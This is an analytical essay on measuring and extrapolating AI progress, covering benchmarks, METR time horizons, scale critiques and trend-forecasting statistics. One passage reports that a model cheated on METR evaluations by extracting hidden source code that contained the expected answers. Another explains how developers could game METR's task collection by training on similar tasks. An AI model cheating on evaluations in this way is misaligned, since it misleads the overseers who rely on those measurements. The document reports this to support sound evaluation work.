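Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that one or two ideas produced most of the improvement, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives the impression that it came from many small ones. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of error on eight H100 chips as quickly as they can. The first record, in May 2024, was about 45 minutes, and by late 2025 the record was under three. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes how METR classified 77 records up to March 2026 by the depth of the change and the origin of the idea. So many records in under two years mean that most steps were small, though some ideas helped much more than others. A commenter in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits Muon, a new way of adjusting a network during training, with roughly doubling efficiency.

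The two accounts are compatible, because the contest can't reward an idea that helps only at a huge scale. Contestants may redesign the model, but the hardware and the target error are fixed, and the record runs last only minutes. The difference matters for forecasting because yearly progress is more predictable when it comes from many small insights than from a few large ones. Sixteen improvements of 12% each multiply to a gain of about sixfold. A laboratory that expects 16 in a year and finds only 12 still makes a 3.9-fold gain. But if progress consists of single sixfold insights that arrive at random, once a year on average, 37% of years will have none.

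### Would someone else have had the idea?

Several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) and concluded that an invention comes when the culture is ready for it. In AI, for example, two groups independently published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new images, within a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14.

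A simple model shows how much evidence such a coincidence provides. Suppose that each group working on a problem has a steady 10% chance per year of solving it. If the first group to succeed had never existed, the solution would have come about six months later on average in a field of 20 groups, and ten years later in a field of two. The chance that a second group independently solves the problem within three months of the first is 38% with 20 groups and 2.5% with two. A near tie is therefore about 15 times as likely in the crowded field, where no single group matters much.

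Historians can learn much less when only one group is known to have made a discovery. Once somebody publishes a result, rivals stop working on it, so the record never shows how close they were. Discoveries made at about the same time may also not be independent. In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, described within days of each other how they had trained reasoning models. But OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier, and knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to discover.

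Experiments can measure how much an idea improved efficiency, but not how many years its discoverer advanced the field. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM as researchers left it when they moved on. Without the transformer, thousands of people would have spent the following years improving the LSTM or looking for something else. It is plausible that they would have found an alternative, because in 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which reads text in sequence as an LSTM does, and their three-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size. But Gu and Dao could draw on six years of work on transformers, so Mamba can't show how long it would have taken to find an alternative without that work.

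### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as the growth rate of some result divided by the number of researchers producing it. The number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years. Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, as it did with chips, but only if the research effort keeps growing.

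By the same calculation, research productivity in AI halves in less than seven years if the number of AI papers grows by 11% a year, the rate Davidson used in 2021, and algorithms keep improving by 2.8 times a year. If the yearly improvement has instead risen to six times, that would offset about five years of growth in the number of papers. Estimates of algorithmic progress are too rough to show which case is right. Counting papers also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, so part of any change in measured productivity may come from a change in that compute.

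Papers have become a worse measure of research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training compute, data and training method, and other leading companies have also become more secretive. A count of publications now gives a lot of weight to universities and companies that share their work, and little to the developers of the most capable models. It also misdates ideas, because a leading company may have been using a method for a year before it appears in print.

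Even a published paper may leave out what made its model perform well. The commenter who wrote about Muon compares Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two families of open models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its paper obviously explains why. Someone who ran a regression on these models alone would conclude that algorithms became about ten times less efficient in two years.

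## Can AI capability be measured well enough to draw a trend?

Any estimate of what caused AI to improve requires a measure of how much it improved. Forecasters who extend a trend need a measure that stays useful for years, and a single benchmark rarely stays useful that long.

### Where single benchmarks fail

The most familiar problem is *saturation*, when the best systems score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. If a model scores 98% on a 50-question test, even a far better successor can answer only one more question correctly.

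Scores distort a trend well before they reach the ceiling. Suppose that every six months the leading model's odds of answering a typical question correctly rise by the same factor, 2.7:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

An analyst who stopped at month 12 would report that progress was speeding up, because the score had risen by 15 points and then by 23, while one who started at month 18 would report a slowdown. But the model's odds rose at a constant rate throughout.

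*Contamination* means that a model saw the test questions or their answers during training. If a model can answer half of a test's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score about 60%. If more answers leak onto the internet every year, scores will rise even if the models' abilities don't improve. Developers can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that METR had one main task collection with a published description of every task. METR seemed to have only six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a company could have improved its result by training on such contests.

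Even a genuine score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

That index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. It combines many benchmarks, so the series can continue after one of them saturates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, class it with *item-response theory*, a set of statistical methods that estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions at the same time. In a simple version, each model has an ability a, each benchmark has a difficulty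 d, and the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model two units better scores 88%, and one two units worse scores 12%.

This lets an analyst compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. If the benchmark's difficulty is 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2. B scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. A newer model, C, scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which puts its ability at 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they have no benchmark in common.

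The chain depends on B, and on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. If C's developers had trained it specifically for the hard benchmark, C would appear better at everything than it is. Using many overlapping benchmarks reduces this risk, but not if developers train for most of them.

The index has no natural unit either. The predicted score depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Multiplying them all by the same number also leaves the predictions unchanged if the formula is adjusted to match. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the ECI can cover many benchmarks because it isn't tied to any outside quantity, but that makes its values harder to interpret. A reader can't tell from a gain of five points what a model can now do.

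### How the time horizon works

METR measures AI capability in a unit from outside the test, human working time. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in the time it takes a human, at which METR expects the system to succeed half the time. The *80% time horizon* is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

METR begins with a collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. Some are short, such as looking up a fact. A longer one, making a Python program faster by running it on graphics chips, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a summary of the original paper.

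METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks, with about four attempts per task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, and a fourth person who fails does not affect the figure. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

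Next, METR runs each AI system on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR estimates α and β for each system. A higher α means a higher chance of success at every task length, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

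tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points fix the curve, with α at about 4.0 and β at about 0.57:

| Human time | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 17 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's predicted success | 94% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% |

By the same formula, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

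A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

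METR's human times come from people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

### How the measurements changed

METR has revised its tasks and its calculations since 2025, and some revisions changed the apparent speed of progress.

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
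| March 2025 | First version | Horizon doubled about every 7 months, 2019–2025 |
| January 2026 | *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks instead of 170 | Doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days |
| March 2026 | Correction of a statistical mistake | Recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20% |
| May 2026 | Warning about long horizons | Values above 16 hours unreliable |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks | Reported doubling time of 3.6 months |

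METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-measured 14 models on an updated set of tasks. The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower values for early models and higher values for recent ones make the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had reused its old measurements for models from before 2023.

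The software that connects a model to its tasks also affects the measurement. When METR changed this software but kept the original tasks, its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were within the wide error bars.

METR's measurements were weakest for long tasks. The January version of its task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says she does not take the central figure literally. She adds that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

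An invented example shows why the interval gets so wide. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available. A curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 13 hours. If the model succeeds at 70% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve falls to 50% at 30 hours, and if it succeeds at 80%, at 280 hours. With 20 eight-hour tasks, each 10-point increase is only two more successes, and all three estimates are for tasks longer than any tested.

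By March, METR had warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that results had become more sensitive to analytic choices as the tasks saturated. It published the notice about values above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well GPT-6 Astra answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model saturated 10 of the 37 benchmarks, scoring at least 98%, so the analysts added ten imaginary ones, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that it would fail them all. They call the result a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on that assumption.

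Cheating also made capability hard to measure in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for breaking the rules, while counting them as failures may hide its ability to do the task honestly.

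METR published its longer tasks on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The most widely repeated figures come from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news site, for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

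Those figures roughly agree with METR's earlier ones. In January METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 5.3 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's was 40 hours about ten months later, the horizon had doubled 2.9 times, or once every 3.4 months. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the doubling times METR calculated in January, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It therefore supports continued fast growth but doesn't show that growth has sped up further.

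### What happens when others redo the analysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems, then checked its predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The flexible curve did better on average on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

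The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI systems is close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task in this collection is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. Correcting for this matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same estimates.

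Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks very well, but its conversion of ability into minutes is doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could flatten again, or rise steeply, among tasks longer than the current ones.

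Their analysis also shows that repeated runs add little information. If six attempts at a task were independent, they would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time, but in the data they did so 83% of the time. A system that fails a task once will usually keep failing it, so METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

The choice of formula makes a fairly small difference. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, and also tried a curve in which the success rate falls exponentially as the time humans need increases. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Those horizons still depend on the people and problems in the sample, so a model's horizon can differ from one kind of work to another.

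The human times are also uncertain, but METR's formula treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added that uncertainty to the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

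The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because a constant error cancels out. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time is unchanged. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. Suppose measured horizons rise from 4 minutes to 8 hours in 35 months, doubling every 5.1 months. If the people METR timed on the longest tasks were unusually fast and needed half the normal time, the true horizon would have reached 16 hours, and the doubling time would be 4.4 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

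The choice of tasks has so far affected the estimated trend more than the estimates of how long people take to do them. Time Horizon 1.1 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, about twice the largest change ErnestScribbler got from varying the human completion times.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data, as did ErnestScribbler, so a flaw in METR's tasks that distorted the original trend would also distort their results.

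### Work that a program cannot score

Software can check the answers to nearly all these tasks. This gives reinforcement learning the clear signal of success it needs, so companies can train models on such tasks very effectively. The trend may therefore describe the kind of work on which AI improves fastest.

Some of METR's November tasks needed judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a few verbal grades are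 not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For the same models at 80% success, the test horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap is large enough to discredit the famous chart.

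These ratios are less precise than they look. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models and estimated their horizons from ECI scores, so errors in both scales affect the result. Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, which would lower the internal figures whatever the model's ability. Still, the direction agrees with other evidence. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, and METR had already found that success rates fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer.

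If horizons on real work were always one thirtieth as long as on tests, they would double just as quickly. They would reach any given length five doublings later, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish this, but if the pattern continues, tests overstate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

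METR has found roughly exponential growth in several other fields, at very different levels, so the software trend is not an isolated case. But the time a task takes humans doesn't always predict whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it predicted success poorly on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Where human time doesn't predict which tasks a system can do, a 50% horizon has little meaning.

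### A scale without equal units

In the August 2026 post "General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis", Gregory Lewis argues that no scale of capability has equal units, so any claim that progress has accelerated depends on the scale used. Better tasks would not resolve this objection. Nguyen and Fithian include the post in their list of critiques.

Lengths have equal units because anyone can lay one ruler against another. Nobody can lay the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 against the gap between GPT-5 and its successor. The problem is easy to see with five imaginary models released a year apart, using the slope of GPT-5's curve:

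| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Doublings since model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 64% | 76% | 84% | 91% |

Progress accelerates in the first row, is steady in the second and slows in the third. All three rows cover the same models, rank them in the same order and contain the same information about what the models can do.

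The ECI has the same weakness. If an analyst replaced each ability a with eᵃ, did the same to each difficulty, and adjusted the formula to match, the new index would predict exactly the same scores. Steady gains on the old index would be accelerating gains on the new one, and the benchmark data could not show which index was right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR used the ECI to measure progress at Anthropic, so this weakness affects the estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

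The objection only partly applies to the time horizon, because hours of human work are a unit defined independently of the test. A 16-hour task takes a person twice as long as an 8-hour one, whatever AI can do, so "the horizon doubled in four months" is a factual claim. Concluding that "AI became more capable at a constant rate" does require equal units of capability, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good reason not to draw that conclusion.

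Many useful claims need only a ranking of models. If one company took twelve months to get from one capability level to another and a rival took six, the rival was faster on every scale that ranks the models the same way. A forecast that some system will complete half of all 40-hour tasks in a stated collection by a stated date does not depend on the scale's units either. But a ranking is not enough to compare the frontier's speed in 2023 and 2026, because the leading models cross each stretch of the scale only once, so the comparison requires measuring the lengths of different stretches.

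For that comparison, the best reply to Lewis is that METR chose its scale before most of the data arrived. Anyone can find a scale on which past progress forms a straight line, but new models need not stay on that line. METR settled on the logarithm of human time in March 2025, when the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later models were above that line, so a forecaster who relied on it would have underestimated progress, whatever the true units of capability are. METR has also changed its tasks since then, which could explain part of the departure from the line. It can check this by running older models on the new tasks. When it did so in January, growth since 2023 was steeper on the new tasks than on the old ones.

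## How far can a trend be carried forward?

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation most thoroughly on the cost of manufactured goods, because many of those records cover decades. Their tests show how fast forecast errors grow, which helps us judge forecasts based on the much shorter records of AI progress.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of components on a chip. Statisticians use *Moore's law* for the broader claim that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. Under *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. In symbols,

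Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−b)

where t is time, x is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas, including these two, on 62 technologies. They ran a *backtest*, fitting each formula to a technology's data up to some past year and then forecasting the later costs, which had been withheld. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. An extra constant makes it easier for a formula to fit accidents in the data that will not recur.

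Moore's law and Wright's law perform almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years and cost falls by about 7% a year, as it would under Moore's law. The two laws give different forecasts only if the growth of production changes. If yearly output stopped growing, Moore's law would still predict a 7% fall every year, while Wright's law would predict a smaller percentage fall each year.

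A forecaster therefore gains little reassurance when the two laws agree. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with forecasts based on time and on training compute, because compute has also grown over time.

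### Why errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so one bad year raises the cost in every later year. If a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average t years ahead, the expected squared error is

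K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term, t, comes from future shocks. Each year adds another, and more past data cannot reduce this part of the error. The second term, t²/m, comes from misjudging the average rate. That mistake is typically K/√m a year, and it accumulates over t years. The two terms are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point the second term is larger.

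Forecasters can apply the same formula to METR's 50% time horizon. The record begins in 2019, so it contains about seven yearly changes. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from the long-run average by half a doubling. The table gives the typical forecast error, in doublings.

| Years ahead | Using 7 years of data | Using 3 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
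| 7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

An error of 2.4 doublings means the true horizon is more than five times as long as the forecast, or less than a fifth as long. Measuring more models within the same three years would hardly help, because in a random walk the estimated average rate depends only on the first and last points.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Allowing for this would make the errors in the table about 1.4 times as large. Forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 16 years, the longest period in the main comparison.

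Errors for AI could be larger still, because the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data that improved fastest were also the most erratic. K was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, K would be about 1.3 doublings a year instead of half a doubling. None of those technologies improved that fast, though, so this estimate is itself an extrapolation.

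Their test was also a little easier than real forecasting. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose cost had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting in the early years of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out.

### From a working week to a working year

METR's results from November 2026 suggest that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, so this time horizon would have to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to reach it. That would take about 40 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, or about 20 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has more recently. If the horizon reached 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours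 around the end of 2029 at the slower rate and in May 2028 at the faster one.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes projections of this kind from two fitted lines, one for models since 2019 and one for models since 2023. It repeats each fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the models to get a range of dates. These ranges don't include uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper presents the dates as extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues.

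An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the rate. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours using all its tasks, but at about 7 hours using only the tasks it had kept private. That difference of about 0.7 of a doubling moves the forecast date for any longer horizon by less than three months at the faster rate and by about five months at the slower one. Switching between the two rates moves the date for a 2,000-hour horizon by 20 months.

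Farmer and Lafond's formula can't settle that choice, because it assumes that the average rate never changes. If AI progress permanently sped up in 2024, the older data are misleading. But if 2024 to 2026 were just good years, a forecaster who ignores the older data loses useful evidence.

Forecasters also have to guess which task length would matter. Nobody has seen a system with a 2,000-hour horizon, so nobody knows whether it could run a software project, replace a research team or do neither. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives dates for two thresholds that forecasters have considered, one month and 125 years of work. With steady exponential growth, the central dates are September 2028 and July 2032, so the choice of threshold alone shifts the forecast by almost four years.

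The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Moss estimates that AI systems would reach 80% success on randomly chosen one-month tasks in October 2030, two years after reaching 50%. Statisticians who work with METR got considerably longer 80% horizons than Moss did, so the gap may be less than two years. In METR's data, as collected by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. The error bars are wide, but the 50% trend may not apply to work that requires higher reliability.

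### Exponential, faster than exponential, or an S-curve?

Exponential growth is a straight line on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic scale. Moss fitted a straight line and three curves to METR's data. Two of the curves bend upwards, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the third levels off.

| Shape on a logarithmic scale | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
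| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (bends upwards) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (bends upwards) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fitted the data about equally well. A METR researcher replied that adding the pre-2023 models, which Moss had left out, would probably favour the straight line or a slight upward bend. When Moss added them, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although the combined data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve matched.

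Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a plateau was plausible. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models that METR had measured, the latest from November 2025. An S-curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its halfway point, and then flattens. They estimated that AI had passed the halfway point on 6 June 2025.

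Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a forecast of their own. They acknowledged that they had judged every curve on the same data used to fit it. They also measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A 20-minute miss therefore counted the same for a model with a ten-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon, which favours a curve that closely follows the few longest horizons.

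METR objects that early data cannot establish where an S-curve will level off. The table shows why, using an imaginary horizon that starts at one hour. The columns give the number of doublings that would have happened under pure exponential growth.

| Curve | 0 doublings | 3 doublings | 6 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 hour | 8.0 hours | 64 hours | 1,024 hours |
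| S-curve with a 10,000-hour ceiling | 1 hour | 8.0 hours | 64 hours | 929 hours |
| S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling | 1 hour | 7.5 hours | 39 hours | 91 hours |

After three doublings, the curves differ by about 7%. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which makes them too imprecise to distinguish the curves. So even if an exponential fits METR's data well today, METR cannot rule out a ceiling only a few doublings away.

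Later measurements count strongly against the particular S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the halfway point. METR's estimates for leading models from April to August 2025 ranged from 1.6 to 2.3 hours, so the ceiling must have been roughly three to four hours. On the same tasks, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the lower end of METR's interval was 5.3 hours.

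Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. Its forecast nearly matches METR's trend until July 2026 and plateaus soon afterwards. METR's November results, with week-long tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months, show no plateau. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is not exact, but the new tasks should still have shown a plateau if growth had stopped well below 40 hours.

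A defender of this model could add a third S-curve for whatever followed reasoning. Ge and colleagues allow for that, since growth in their model continues as long as new breakthroughs arrive. But to predict a plateau, a forecaster would then have to predict that the breakthroughs will stop, and METR's data contain no information about whether they will.

Trend forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. One forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon for answers without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, puts that model's horizon at probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so within months a single model had reached roughly the level forecast for 2030.

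### Predicting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are easier to backtest than time horizons because there are more of them. In 2024, Owen predicted scores directly from training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared that approach with five others, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

Two of the six methods went straight from compute or release date to a score. The other four first predicted a measure of general capability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the model's *Elo rating*, based on people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers. The other was a single number that summarised the model's results on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and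 predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method was typically wrong by about eight points, which is accurate enough to predict whether the next generation of models is likely to nearly solve a benchmark. Few of the 38 models were leading ones, so the small differences in the table mean little. The test also covered only the next group of models each time, so it does not show that the method works five years ahead.

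Release date was a good predictor partly because it reflects growing compute and better methods. But a forecast based on dates alone cannot show what would happen if compute stopped growing, just as Moore's law cannot show what would happen to costs if production stalled.

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% for models with simple tools and 87% for models with the best software built around them. The same model can get very different scores in the two settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple tools and 62% with the best public system. A benchmark forecast therefore needs to specify the tools as well as the date.

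### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. One of Erdil's examples is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do at the time. The table did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, all of which had become important uses by 2025. Someone who extended the trends in the table would have predicted improvements in the listed abilities but missed the new ones.

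This failure also has a statistical reason. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a test. Its true success rate could be 10% or 0.01%, and 20 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish the two. If the odds of success rise by a factor of 2.7 every six months, a model that starts at 10% will reach 50% in about 13 months, while one that starts at 0.01% will need more than four and a half years.

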